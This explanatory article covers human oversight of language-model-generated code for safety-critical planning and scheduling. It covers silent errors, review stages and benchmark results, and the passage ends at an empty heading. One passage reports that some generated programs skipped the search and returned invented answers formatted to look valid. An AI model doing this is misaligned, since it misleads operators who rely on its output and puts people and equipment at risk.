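# Human oversight of code written by language models for safety-critical planning and scheduling

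## Planning and scheduling software, and how language models come to write it

Planning and scheduling programs work out what an organisation will do, in what order, and with which people and machines. Grid operators use them to divide demand among power stations, and factories use them to order jobs. Ports and railways use them to manage traffic, and space agencies use them to plan a spacecraft's daily activities. For decades specialists wrote these programs by hand. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, now write some of them from a description in ordinary language. *Generated code* means code that a language model writes in this way, whether or not a person edits it afterwards. Such code can produce a plan that looks sensible but puts people or equipment at risk. Human oversight means checking, correcting and approving the code, or the plan it produces,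 before anyone acts on the plan.

### What the software does

Planning software chooses which actions to take. Scheduling software assigns each already chosen action a time and the resources it needs, such as a machine, a crew or a stretch of track.

In practice, planning and scheduling overlap. *Bridging the Gap Between Planning and Scheduling* (Smith, Frank and Jónsson, 2000) describes a spacecraft that has time for scientific observations between engine firings on its way to a distant planet. To observe a target, the craft must turn towards it, which can take up to 30 minutes. Its instruments point in different directions, and each must be calibrated on a target of its own before use. Turning uses fuel, and observing uses power, which the solar panels restore at a rate that depends on which way they face. Choosing the observations is planning and ordering them is scheduling, but nobody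 can settle one before the other, because the choice of instrument changes how long the turn takes. The paper describes much the same problem in maintenance work, where the choice of facility, tools and staff affects how long each repair takes and which repair can go first.

A *constraint* is a rule that every plan or schedule must obey, such as that two jobs may not use one machine at the same time. A plan or schedule is *feasible* if it obeys every constraint. The *objective* is the quantity that the program tries to minimize or maximize, such as the time at which the last job finishes. A *solver* is a general program that searches for the best solution to a problem stated as variables (the decisions to be made), constraints and an objective. Researchers often compare other methods against Gurobi, a commercial solver.

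The electricity grid gives a compact example. Shen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *ProOPF*, work with a calculation called optimal power flow, which dates from 1962. Its variables *x* are the voltages around the network and the output of each generator. The objective *f(x)* is the total cost of generation: a generator with output *P* costs *aP² + bP + c*, and the program adds these up. The solver has to

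minimise *f(x)*, subject to *g(x) = 0*, *h(x) ≤ 0*, and upper and lower bounds on *x*.

*g* stands for the balance of power at every node of the network, and *h* for the heat limit on every line. The bounds keep voltages and generator outputs within their permitted range. The solver checks a dispatch only against these formulas. If somebody leaves one line's limit out of *h*, the solver will treat a dispatch that overloads the line as feasible, and that dispatch may well be the cheapest.

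### When a schedule is a safety matter

NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) applies the term *safety-critical* to anything that could lead to severe injury, major damage or mission failure if it is built or performed wrongly, or if a fault in it is left uncorrected. Software is safety-critical if it does any one of the following: contributes to a hazard, controls or mitigates one, controls a safety-critical function, limits the damage afterwards, or detects a dangerous state and corrects it. The same test applies to auto-generated code, which NASA counts as software. The classification is based on a hazard analysis, which studies what could cause harm in the whole system and takes its other protections into account, so the same scheduling program may be safety-critical in one plant and not in another.

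Some of this software acts on equipment directly, but much of it only advises people. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Computing System Safety* (2021), a guide for companies that launch rockets, covers both kinds and lists software that schedules safety-related functions among the items an operator should examine. One of its scales, taken from US military and industry standards, runs from software that controls hardware with no chance for anyone to intervene, through software whose commands a person must complete, to software that only informs a decision.

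The fact that a person makes the final decision is, on its own, a weak reason to treat a scheduling program as harmless, because wrong information can also be dangerous. The FAA has a separate category, "critical informational", for faults that give the operator wrong information that is not readily recognisable as wrong and can lead to a harmful action. Suppose a maintenance timetable has a crew starting work on a section of track at 02:10 and shows the section closed until 03:00, when the closure actually ends at 02:00. The program doesn't move anyone itself, but the dispatcher sees nothing wrong with the timetable and sends the crew. In its guidance on data, the British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) says that advisory systems rely on a trained operator to catch problems, but that the data have grown too large and complex for this to be a reasonable expectation.

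### Why organisations want a language model to write it

In the older way of producing such a program, described in *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a stakeholder explains the task and its rules, specialists in the trade interpret them, experts in operations research (the mathematics of decisions like these) write the formulas, and technically trained modellers turn the formulas into code. People with the right mix of skills are scarce, the work is expensive, and a modest change in the rules can require revising both the formulas and the code. *The FrontierOR Challenge* (Wang, Hajek and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a new routing or scheduling problem can take up to several weeks of specialist effort.

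*EvoOpt-LLM* (2026) starts from the observation that industrial scheduling models rarely stay the same. For example, a factory may need a model already in service to account for machine setup times or for a limit on the number of workers in each period.

Disruptions are another reason to have language models write this software. Zhao, Si and colleagues (2026) point out in *MAFIG* that one late vessel in a port upsets the allocation of berths, then the cranes, then the yard. Shen and colleagues argue that power grid operators dispatching in real time have no time to rewrite and debug code by hand when something unexpected happens. This motive is the most awkward for oversight, because operators with no time to write code also have little time to read it.

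### Four things a language model may write

In most research so far, language models write a mathematical model for a solver. The code declares the variables, constraints and objective, and the solver searches for a solution. Sánchez-Fernández, Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira (2026), in *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*, tried this on six problems, including a flow shop (every job visits the machines in the same order), a job shop (each job has its own route) and automated warehouses. A safety rule in such a model is usually written in one or a few separate lines, so a reader who knows the notation can look for it.

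Solvers are sometimes too slow. Wang and colleagues report that Gurobi, given an hour, does not reach a proven best answer on 46% of the large test cases in *FrontierOR* (2026), a set of 180 problems from the research literature. The alternative is a purpose-built algorithm with its own method of search. In the *FrontierOR* tests, the language model receives a description of the problem and the data format, and writes a complete program that reads a case and returns a solution. The program may split the problem into parts, improve a rough schedule through small changes, or call a solver for some of the work. Language models can also help write smaller pieces of scheduling software. *Large Language Models for Operations Research* (2026), a survey, mentions a method that designs scheduling rules for job shops where conditions change during the work. A constraint can be hard to find in such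 code. For example, two jobs may stay apart only because of the order in which the program places them, and a later edit for speed could undo that without changing anything labelled as a safety rule.

A command sequence is a plan in executable form, such as "move here, close the gripper, wait, open the valve." *DScheLLM* (2026) cites one example, a system that turns a conversation in plain language into tasks a robot can carry out. The Mars rover drives described later, under the steps of approval, are another. A sequence may not include the rules it must follow, such as which zones are forbidden, so the reviewer also needs those rules and often a simulator.

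Control logic is the software closest to the machinery. It usually runs on a programmable logic controller, a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and switches motors, pumps and valves in a short, repeating cycle. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (Chigullapally, Vittala and colleagues, 2026) describes how Stuxnet, a piece of malicious software, manipulated the controllers of uranium centrifuges and physically destroyed equipment. Human attackers did this deliberately, but an innocent mistake in control logic can also destroy equipment. The reviewer also has no finished schedule to inspect, and must instead check that the safety rules hold for whatever sensor readings come next.

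### Code for keeps and code for the moment

Some generated code is written once and then runs for months. The main track of the contest that Wang and colleagues organise follows this pattern. Teams submit an algorithm, and the organisers run it on cases the teams have never seen. A company that works this way can justify a slow, thorough review because one review covers every later run, as long as neither the code nor the kind of data changes.

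Zhao and colleagues built a system that is close to the opposite. When an emergency arises, one language model finds the scheduling functions that it affects and another rewrites them or adds new ones. In their port simulations, this took 0.33 seconds on average. People cannot review code that quickly, so they have to decide beforehand which functions the model may alter, or check the schedule afterwards. The system also saves the new functions in a library for future use. A function written for one emergency may run again in quite different circumstances, which is a good reason to review the library later, even when there was no time to review the function before it was first used.

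Other systems fall between these and alter an existing program. *EvoOpt-LLM* adds variables and constraints to a model already in use and preserves its objective and core structure. Shen and colleagues treat every request to the grid model as a change to one base model, and they limited the changes in their training data to sets drawn up by experts. An organisation that works this way can examine the base model thoroughly once and then focus its daily reviews on the changes. It must still check the base model and the changes together from time to time, because a change that looks harmless can interact with what is already there.

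### From request to execution

In one of Shen and colleagues' sample requests, an operator reports "heatwave conditions with elevated risk of transmission line thermal sag". Hot lines stretch and hang lower, so they should carry less power.

1. The request arrives in the operator's own words. A person can still ask what the operator means, and which lines.
2. The *specification*, the agreed written statement of what the code must do, including its safety rules, turns this into something definite: lower the limits on these lines by this much, and keep every other limit. The request settles only the direction of the change. Somebody has to supply the figure or accept the one that the language model proposes.
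3. The language model writes the code, in this case a change to the base model. A person can read it, or run it on cases with a known answer.
4. The code runs and the solver returns a plan, here an output for each generator. A person can inspect the plan, or have a separate program test it against the limits.
5. Execution follows when an operator, or an automatic link, sends those outputs to the power stations. Up to that moment a person can withhold the plan; after it, people can only watch, correct and stop.

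An *approval step* is a point at which work stops until a named person accepts it. An organisation can put one between any two of these stages. If it includes none, the operator's sentence is the last human input before the generators respond.

The specification is the stage most easily lost. In the multi-agent design of Sánchez-Fernández and colleagues, the system writes out the variables, constraints and objective before it writes the code, so people can read an intermediate document. In the single-pass tests of *FrontierOR*, the language model goes straight from the description to a program. In the older process, specialists routinely produced intermediate documents as they handed work to one another, and each handover gave somebody a chance to object. An organisation that replaces this process with one request and one program loses those chances unless it deliberately restores them.

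### What exactly a person reviews

"A human reviewed it" can mean at least three different things, because the specification, the code and the finished schedule are separate objects.

Li and colleagues make part of the distinction exact. They call the problem description *P*, the mathematical model *M* and the solver code *S*, and treat the whole as sound only if two separate tests succeed:

*R(P, M, S) = R*sym*(P, M)* and *R*imp*(M, S)*.

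The first test is whether the mathematical model matches the description. It fails if, for example, "exactly two" has become "at most two". The second test is whether the code correctly implements the model. It fails if, for example, a whole group of constraints appears in the formulas but not in the program. A reviewer who only compares the code with the formulas will always miss the first kind of error.

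Neither test checks whether the description itself is right. Specification review does that, and it needs someone who knows the plant or the railway but may not need a programmer. NASA similarly distinguishes verification, which confirms that a product reflects its stated requirements, from validation, which confirms that it serves its intended use. Code that matches a faulty specification passes verification but fails validation.

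A person or an *independent checker* can review the finished schedule without reading the code that produced it. An independent checker is a separately built program that tests whether a plan obeys the rules without relying on that code. The checkers in the contest of Wang and colleagues test every constraint and recalculate the objective from the decisions in the solution. They reject a solution if its reported objective differs from the recalculated one by more than a set tolerance, usually 0.5%. In one track, the organisers say "we verify the solutions, not the process", and teams may use any software they like on their own machines.

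That makes schedule review attractive for code nobody has time to read, but each review covers only one schedule, whereas a sound code review carries over to later runs. An independent checker is also only as complete as the rules its builders had. If they worked from the same specification as the language model, the checker will lack any rule the specification omits. The FAA regards deficient requirements as the largest single factor in the failure of software and computing system projects.

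## How generated code can run without failing and still give an unsafe schedule

A *silent error* is a fault in code that runs normally but returns a plausible plan for the wrong problem. It is harder to notice than a crash, which visibly stops the program. In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave a language model three rounds to review and correct its own faulty solver code on IndustryOR, a set of industrial test problems. The model repaired 66.7% of the errors that had made the program crash or the solver report that no solution existed, but only 21.4% of the silent errors, which were more common.

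### Two pumps and a missing rule

Suppose a plant has two cooling pumps, A and B, and at least one must always run. Two crews need to service both pumps and inspect a valve, finishing all three jobs as soon as possible. Servicing a pump takes 4 hours, during which the pump is off, and inspecting the valve takes 2 hours. Each job occupies one crew from start to finish.

Let *a*, *b* and *v* be the hours at which the two services and the valve inspection start, none of them earlier than hour 0, and let *C* be the hour at which the last job ends. The solver has to

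minimise *C*, subject to

*a* + 4 ≤ *C*, *b* + 4 ≤ *C*, *v* + 2 ≤ *C*,

at most two jobs in progress at any moment, and

*a* + 4 ≤ *b* or *b* + 4 ≤ *a*.

The last line is the pump rule, which requires one service to end before the other begins. The two services therefore take at least 8 hours. All the work fits in 8 hours if one crew services pump A from hour 0 to hour 4 and pump B from hour 4 to hour 8, while the other crew inspects the valve.

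Suppose the generated code contains everything except the last line. The solver assigns one crew to each pump at hour 0, schedules the valve inspection from hour 4 to hour 6, and reports an optimal schedule of 6 hours. The plant has no cooling for the first 4 hours. Staggering the pump services within the 6 hours would still leave the plant without cooling for at least 2 hours, because each service takes 4 hours.

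Nothing in the output looks wrong, and the solver solved the problem it was given. The faulty code even looks better than the correct code, because removing a rule only adds schedules for the solver to choose from, so the best finishing time can get shorter but never longer. Anyone who compares the two versions by finishing time therefore has a reason to prefer the one that stops the cooling.

### Why a matching answer does not prove the code correct

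If the same plant has only one crew, the crew does the jobs one after another, which takes 4 + 4 + 2 = 10 hours in any order. The correct code and the faulty code both return 10 hours, so a test that compares finishing times passes. Inspecting the finished schedule would not reveal the fault either, because one crew cannot service two pumps at once, so every schedule keeps a pump running. The fault appears only when the plant takes on a second crew and somebody changes the number of crews in the data from 1 to 2, with no change to the code that passed the test.

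A constraint *binds* in a case if it prevents the solver from finding a better answer. The pump rule binds with two crews but not with one. Testing the code on a case where a rule does not bind cannot show whether the code contains that rule.

With one crew, the faulty code returns a safe schedule, but in other cases its schedule can be unsafe even when its finishing time matches the correct code's. Suppose the plant has three crews and the valve inspection takes 8 hours instead of 2. The correct code returns 8 hours because the two services can be done one after the other during the inspection. The faulty code also returns 8 hours, but nothing in it prevents the services from overlapping, so the solver may well start both at hour 0.

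| Crews | Valve inspection | Correct code | Faulty code | Time without cooling under the faulty code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 hours | 8 hours | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| 1 | 2 hours | 10 hours | 10 hours | none |
| 3 | 8 hours | 8 hours | 8 hours | anything from 0 to 4 hours |

Li and colleagues treat a matching value as one observation at the very end of the process, and they give other ways it can mislead. A cost missing from the code may happen to be zero in the tested case. The slip from "exactly two" to "at most two" goes unnoticed if the best solution uses two anyway. They also warn against treating every difference from a reference program as an error. For instance, minimising the negative of profit is equivalent to maximising profit.

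Most research on generated solver code has nevertheless judged success mainly by the final value. This practice also affects how researchers train automatic judges of such code. Zhou and colleagues sorted sampled programs by whether the answer matched the reference to within one part in a million, then trained their judge on pairs of good and bad programs. By that measure, the faulty pump code would count as a good example when tried with one crew. The remedy is to test on cases where each safety rule binds, as described later with the other tests.

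### Objective, variables, constraints and implementation

Li and colleagues worked with operations research experts to sort these errors into 83 types. Of these, 18 concern the objective, 18 the variables, 31 the constraints and 16 the implementation, where the formulas are turned into a program. An error in any of these four categories can leave the plant without cooling.

Errors in the objective include turning a strict rule into a price. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, a tank in a chemical plant must never fall below a safety level, but the code merely adds a penalty to the cost when it does. If the penalty is small, the solver will pay it. The pump plant shows how small is too small. Suppose the code drops the pump rule and instead adds *λ* hours to the score for every hour without cooling. A schedule that ends at hour *C*, somewhere between 6 and 8, leaves the plant without cooling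 for at least 8 − *C* hours, so the solver minimises

*C* + *λ*(8 − *C*).

If *λ* is above 1, the solver chooses the safe 8-hour schedule. If it is below 1, the solver chooses 6 hours, which leaves 2 hours without cooling. Other errors in the objective may only waste money. *OptiLoop* (2026) lists one in which the code never uses a cost that is in the data.

A schedule can break a rule that is written correctly in the code if the variables are declared wrongly. Suppose *r*A and *r*B are each 1 when their pump is running and 0 when it is not, so the pump rule is *r*A + *r*B ≥ 1 for every hour. If the code allows these variables to be any number between 0 and 1, the solver can satisfy the rule by setting both to 0.5. A pump can only be on or off, so a later step may round both values to 0, which turns both pumps off. A reviewer who searches for the pump rule will find it written correctly,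 because the error is in a variable declaration elsewhere in the program.

The code may omit a constraint, as in the pump example, or encode a different one from the one intended. If job *j* may start only after job *i* ends, its start time must be at least the start of *i* plus the duration of *i*. Li and colleagues describe code that adds the duration of *j* instead. In the plant, a 2-hour inspection that must follow a 4-hour pump service could then start at hour 2, while the other crew is still working inside the pump. The two formulas agree when both jobs take equally long, so a test that used only the two pump services would also miss this error. In another of their examples, a major repair must continue without interruption once it starts, but the code checks only that the total repair time is right, so the solver can split the repair across separate days.

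Implementation errors occur when the formulas are right but the program doesn't follow them. For example, the formulas may require a running pump in every hour, but the loop that should add this rule for each hour adds it only for the first. The solver can then schedule work on pump B to start an hour after work on pump A and still finish in 6 hours, which leaves no cooling from hour 1 to hour 4. The program can also go wrong after the solver has finished. If a plant replans every day, its code may solve today's problem correctly and then print yesterday's schedule.

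Purpose-built algorithms, which do their own searching, can fail in a way that solver models cannot. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) had three language models write programs for 100 puzzles, scheduling tasks and similar problems. Some of the programs stopped searching after a set number of steps and returned an invented answer in the correct format. One program, written by OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, was supposed to fit squares into a larger square without overlap. In large cases, it skipped the search and put every square in the same corner. The equivalent in a maintenance schedule would be to start every job at hour 0.

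An error is dangerous when it makes the code too loose, because the solver can then choose something forbidden. Code that is too strict returns an expensive schedule or none at all, and people tend to notice both. *ORSMT* (2026) uses a logic solver to compare generated code with the intended problem. Of 1,905 outputs that it showed to be wrong, 1,114 allowed decisions that the problem forbids and 1,232 excluded decisions that the problem permits, with some doing both. ReLoop, which checks code by running it, gave a verdict on 1,109 of the 1,114 loose programs and passed 1,090 of those 1,109.

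### Misread, left out, or never told

The program can lack the pump rule because the language model misread the rule or left it out of the code, or because nobody mentioned it. The program may be identical in all three cases, but the remedies differ.

Wang, Song and colleagues traced the causes of 750 wrong answers from solver-based programs by hand. All 750 came from the twelve problems with the most failures, so the shares below describe hard cases, not generated code in general.

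The model misread the problem in about a quarter of the answers. In 16%, it wrote code for a familiar problem that resembled the one it was given. For example, a task about a buyer who may skip some cities became the classic travelling salesman problem, in which the route has to visit every city. In another 10%, the model misread a code in the data, such as a 0 that meant "free to use" but that the program treated as "no connection". Li and colleagues also list rules that should hold "for every time period" but end up holding only for some. The same error would turn the pump rule into a requirement that one pump run at some point during the day.

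The largest share, 38%, came from leaving out a stated rule. Each problem description contained four to ten rules, and the programs included most of them. If the code includes only seven of nine rules, the solver finds the best schedule under those seven and reports "optimal". The researchers' system sent error messages back to the model for up to four rounds of correction, but a missing rule produces no error message.

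Generated code can also implement only part of a rule. *Canonical Intermediate Representation for LLM-based optimization problem formulation and code generation* (Lyu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) points out that one operational rule often needs several constraints, and gives the example of an aircraft that must have maintenance every 100 flight hours. The code has to add up the hours flown, reset the count after each maintenance, and forbid any flight that would take the count past 100. A program with only the first two parts has maintenance code in many places but doesn't enforce the limit.

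The remaining 36% arose because the description did not make clear how to write down the answer. In a kidney exchange problem, for instance, all three models marked an unmatched pair in a way that the checking program rejected. These "wrong" answers may therefore reflect a mismatch in notation and not a bad plan. Such a mismatch can still do harm in a plant, if one system uses a blank for "pump available" and another uses it for "status unknown".

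Omitting unstated safety rules is a more serious problem. In *Opt-Verifier*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, a problem about sending as much water as possible through a chain of reservoirs. The model left out the rule that the water entering an intermediate reservoir must equal the water leaving it, which the problem description had not stated, presumably because it seemed obvious. The model included the rule when the researchers had it work from the standard maximum flow problem.

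That prompt worked because the rule is in every textbook on the subject, unlike rules specific to one plant. A language model might infer that cooling matters, but it can't infer that pumps A and B back each other up, or that a third pump on the drawing has been out of use since spring. Comparing the code with the specification can reveal a misread or omitted rule. The separate specification review described earlier covers rules missing from the specification itself.

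### What experts found in 6,292 outputs

Li and colleagues also studied how the four kinds of error occur in practice. They took 484 problems from existing test collections, for which operations research experts had certified a correct set of formulas and a correct program. Thirteen language models, nine general and four with extra training for this kind of work, each attempted every problem, producing 6,292 outputs. Experts compared each output with the certified version and marked which of the four kinds of error it contained. If the code copied a mistake in the formulas, they did not count the mistake again as an implementation error.

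Across the models, 2,084 outputs (33%) were wrong. Errors in the variables appeared in 1,126 outputs, implementation errors in 675, constraint errors in 571 and errors in the objective in 92. Some outputs had more than one kind. One very small model, Qwen3-4b, produced 397 of the 675 outputs with implementation errors. Without it, constraint errors outnumber implementation errors by 531 to 278.

The appendix gives results for each model. The second column below shows how many of the 484 answers matched the reference value, and the third shows how many of the matching answers the experts judged wrong.

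| Model | Answer matched | Wrong despite matching | Most common kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.5 | 429 | 17 (4.0%) | variables |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 414 | 21 (5.1%) | variables |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 409 | 23 (5.6%) | variables |
| GLM-4.5-air | 398 | 21 (5.3%) | variables |
| Gemini-2.5-flash-lite | 394 | 66 (16.8%) | variables |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 388 | 4 (1.0%) | variables |
| Qwen3-8b | 375 | 26 (6.9%) | implementation |
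| Qwen3-32b | 343 | 84 (24.5%) | variables |
| Qwen3-4b | 76 | 11 (14.5%) | implementation |
| SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B (extra training) | 437 | 89 (20.4%) | constraints |
| OptMATH-Qwen2.5-7B (extra training) | 402 | 58 (14.4%) | constraints |
| LLMOPT-Qwen2.5-14B (extra training) | 369 | 50 (13.6%) | variables |
| ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B (extra training) | 354 | 110 (31.1%) | constraints |

In total, 4,788 outputs gave answers that matched the reference, but 580 of them, about one in eight, were still wrong. For ORLM-LLaMA-3-8B the share was 31.1%. A test that only compared answers would have passed 28% of all the wrong outputs. It would also have ranked SIRL-Qwen2.5-7B first, although that model comes seventh when only outputs that were correct throughout are counted.

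These percentages are weak evidence about the best current models, because Li and colleagues left out stronger ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which found the problems too easy to produce enough errors to study. Nearly half of the 484 problems came from a collection of easy ones. On the much harder problems in *FrontierOR*, constraint errors were still the largest category for Claude Opus 4.6, at 39.1% of its errors, but implementation errors were the largest for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Fable 5. Those figures include crashes as well as silent errors.

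The experts also did not grade errors by potential harm. An output that sends 2.4 trucks counts the same as one that omits a safety limit, so the large number of errors in the variables does not make them the most dangerous kind.

### An automatic detector and its false alarms

Li and colleagues' system, OptArgus, looks for these errors automatically. It receives the problem description, the formulas and the code. A coordinating component selects which of four specialists to call, one for each family of error. All four use the same language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, with different instructions. Fixed rules then remove duplicates and weak findings, and the system reports whatever is left, which may be nothing. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the whole task in a single request.

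*OptArgus* raised false alarms on 14.7% of the 484 certified correct versions. The single request raised them on 51.7%, so a reviewer who relied on it would have spent time on about half of the correct versions.

The researchers also made 1,266 test cases by planting a single error in a correct version. The first finding in *OptArgus*'s report had the right error family in 76.7% of cases and the exact type in 40.3%. A person who follows up the report will therefore often look for the wrong type of error, though in the right part of the program.

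For the 6,292 real outputs, Li and colleagues give a combined score called F1:

F1 = 2*TP* / (2*TP* + *FP* + *FN*).

*TP* is the number of wrong outputs that the detector flagged, *FP* the number of correct outputs it flagged, and *FN* the number of wrong outputs it missed. A perfect detector scores 1. *OptArgus* scored 0.617 and the single request 0.521. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a detector that flagged every output without reading any would score 0.498, catching all 2,084 wrong outputs and raising 4,208 false alarms.

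*OptArgus*'s F1 score of 0.617 does not show how many wrong outputs it missed. If its misses and false alarms were equal in number, it would have missed 38% of the wrong outputs. Its score was somewhat lower for constraint errors (0.579) and much lower for implementation errors (0.431).

The results also depend on the language model inside the detector. When the researchers replaced DeepSeek-V3.2 with Qwen3-Max-Preview, the F1 score hardly changed, at 0.598, but false alarms on correct code rose from 14.7% to 27.3%. An organisation that changes the detector's model would need to measure the false alarm rate again.

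## How often generated planning and scheduling code is wrong

Measured failure rates for generated code range from below 1% to 100%. The tasks differ in difficulty, and each research team defines failure differently, so a rate means little unless the reader knows what was counted as a failure.

### 180 problems from the research literature

The most detailed figures come from *FrontierOR*, the set of 180 large planning problems. The problems come from papers published between 1992 and 2025 on subjects such as vehicle routing, job scheduling and power generation. The researchers had Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, turn each paper into a plain description, a set of formulas, test data, a Gurobi program and a checker. Fifteen operations researchers then spent three weeks comparing the results with the original papers. They found that some Gurobi programs lacked constraints and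 some checkers were incomplete or tested nothing. On average, each problem went through two or three rounds of repair.

The language model never sees the formulas, the test data or the checker. The test has four steps:

1. The model writes a complete program. If the program crashes, the model may try to repair it, up to five times.
2. The program solves one tiny case. If it takes too long, breaks a rule or returns a plan more than 10% worse than Gurobi's, it goes no further.
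3. The program solves five large cases, with one hour and one processor core for each. A typical large case has about 40,000 variables and 18,000 constraints.
4. The checker tests each plan against every constraint, and the researchers compare the feasible plans with Gurobi's for quality and speed.

For a problem that minimises cost, the measure of quality is the gap

*g* = (*f* − *f*G) / |*f*G|,

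where *f* is the cost of the program's plan and *f*G the cost of Gurobi's. A plan passes if *g* is at most 0.01, meaning that it costs no more than 1% extra. A plan cheaper than Gurobi's has a negative gap and also passes.

In the table, "ran" is a share of the 180 problems, and the other percentages are shares of the 900 large cases.

| Model | Released | Ran | Feasible within an hour | Also within 1% of Gurobi | Also at least as fast |
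|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 99% | 69% | 60% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 99% | 58% | 44% | 30% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 98% | 47% | 38% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 98% | 46% | 42% | 26% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | August 2026 | 99% | 44% | 32% | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 93% | 39% | 35% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | July 2026 | 93% | 34% | 29% | 22% |
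| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 92% | 30% | 22% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 94% | 28% | 22% | 16% |
| Grok-4.20 | March 2026 | 94% | 21% | 18% | 12% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Plus | September 2025 | 87% | 17% | 13% | 8% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | April 2025 | 81% | 9% | 8% | 4% |

The best model's programs ran on 99% of the problems but gave feasible plans on only 69% of the large cases. For the weakest model, the figures were 81% and 9%. That a program runs is therefore poor evidence that its plans are usable.

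Claude Fable 5 had the best feasibility score, 69%, and memory of the source papers explains little of it. Given only the titles, the model could describe specific details of the methods in 103 of the 180 papers, but excluding the problems based on those papers lowers its score only to 67%.

Exact formulas did not reliably help either. On 50 of the problems, five of the stronger models received the correct formulas along with the description. Their average feasibility fell from 49% to 46%. Claude Fable 5 improved from 62% to 68%, but GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 42% to 31%. An exact specification gives a reviewer something to compare the code with, but these results give no reason to expect code written from one to need less checking.

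The highest-scoring models also tend to write code that is harder to review. Nearly all of LLaMA-4-Maverick's programs pass the whole problem to the solver. Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.6 and some other recent models more often write their own search methods, where a constraint can be hard to find.

### What a failed case means

Claude Fable 5's programs gave no feasible plan in 31% of the large cases, but the share of unsafe plans may be much lower. A case counts as "not feasible" if the program breaks a rule, runs past the one-hour limit, crashes, writes the plan in the wrong format or reports an objective that does not match its own decisions. If a program fails the tiny case, all five large cases also count as failures, even if its only fault was a plan that cost 11% too much. The 31% is therefore an upper limit on the share of large cases that involved a broken rule.

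Safety depends partly on whether anyone would notice a failure. If a program runs out of time, the operator is left without a plan, which may be serious but is obvious, unlike a silent error.

One of the problems in *FrontierOR* is to decide when to switch generators on and off and how much each should produce. All the generators are initially off, and each can produce only a limited amount just after it is switched on. Qwen3.8-Max's program limited the change in output from each period to the next, but not from the initial "off" state to the first period. In the tiny case, its plan had a generator producing 166.88 units in the first period, although the limit was 140. A grid operator who followed this plan would be relying on power that the generator could not deliver. Claude Fable 5 wrote a separate rule for the first period, and its plan passed.

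Gemini 3.1 Pro made a different kind of mistake on a problem in graph colouring, the mathematics behind timetables in which certain events may not share a slot. Its program kept a count of the remaining conflicts but changed what the count measured partway through. It then returned a plan with two conflicting items in the same group as if no conflicts remained. In both cases the checker found the error, and the program gave no warning.

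### Repeated improvement against feedback

Those scores come from programs that the models could revise only after a crash. The researchers also tested letting a model revise programs that ran but performed badly. For the 50 hardest problems, they started from the programs written by Claude Fable 5, the best model on those problems. Three automatic systems then tried to improve each program, all using GPT-5.6-Sol to write the revisions. Each system could try 20 versions per problem. It ran each version on the tiny case and one large case, and got back the gap, the running time and the checker's list of broken rules. The researchers then ran the selected version on the four large cases that had not been used during revision.

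On these 200 unseen cases, feasibility rose from 65% to 89% with a system called OpenEvolve, 93% with EoH and 96% with CORAL. (Several of the *FrontierOR* researchers belong to the team that built CORAL.) GPT-5.6-Sol had reached only 16% on the hard problems when it wrote programs from scratch. A model that does poorly on first attempts can evidently be good at repairing a program when given a list of the rules the program breaks.

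However, the score that combines feasibility, quality and speed fell after revision on 7 to 10 of the 50 problems, depending on the system. All the revisions to a program targeted the same large case, and what worked there did not always work elsewhere. One program for cutting patterns passed its development case but ran out of time on all four unseen cases. A program for allocating berths in a port cut its gap from 9.5% to 2.5% in development, but its gap rose above 1% on three unseen cases. All of its plans stayed feasible, so the revisions reduced their quality without making them unsafe.

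A third program is more worrying, because although its plans improved in development, one of its plans for the unseen cases exceeded a resource limit. The program had a fallback for when its main method failed, and the fallback enforced the timing rules but not all the resource limits. Such a fallback can give the operator an invalid plan without warning, when otherwise the operator would get no plan and know that the program had failed.

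These gains also depended on a checker that covered every rule. A site without such a checker can feed crashes and running times back to the model, but not broken rules. If the checker lacks a rule, repeated revision may make the program worse, because a version that ignores the rule can score better, as in the pump example.

### Requests to change a power grid model

Four power-system experts wrote the 121 test requests that Shen and colleagues used. Each is for a change to a standard grid model. Some give exact figures, such as "Increase active loads at Bus 7 by 10%" (a bus is a node of the network). Others, like the heatwave request quoted earlier, only describe a situation. Some also require a new kind of rule or objective, such as a rule that the grid must keep working if any one component fails. A generated program passes if its objective value matches that of the experts' program.

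The table shows how many requests each model got right when the prompt included a few worked examples.

| What the request contains | Requests | GPT-5.2 | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek V3.2 | Gemini 3.0 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact figures | 36 | 12 | 28 | 34 | 34 |
| Exact figures and a structural change | 29 | 3 | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| A situation only | 30 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A situation and a structural change | 26 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

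Requests that only describe a situation, such as a heatwave, storm or sudden outage, were much harder, even though the researchers supplied the figures when they ran the code. The language models had to work out which loads or limits should change and in which direction, and none managed this more than twice in 56 attempts. Operators most need to change their own models quickly during these events.

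An operator would have noticed some of these failures, because GPT-5.2 often wrote code that did not run. When its code did run, it was usually right.

Results improved when the researchers added guidance on the grid software, example programs, and advice on turning a described situation into changes to the model. GPT-5.2 then got 8 of the 30 situation requests right and 7 of the 26 that also needed a structural change. Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 7 and 6 right. A grid company could write similar guidance for its own network, but on these figures about three quarters of such requests would still fail. These language models are older than the best ones in *FrontierOR*, so current ones may do better.

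### Industrial-scale models

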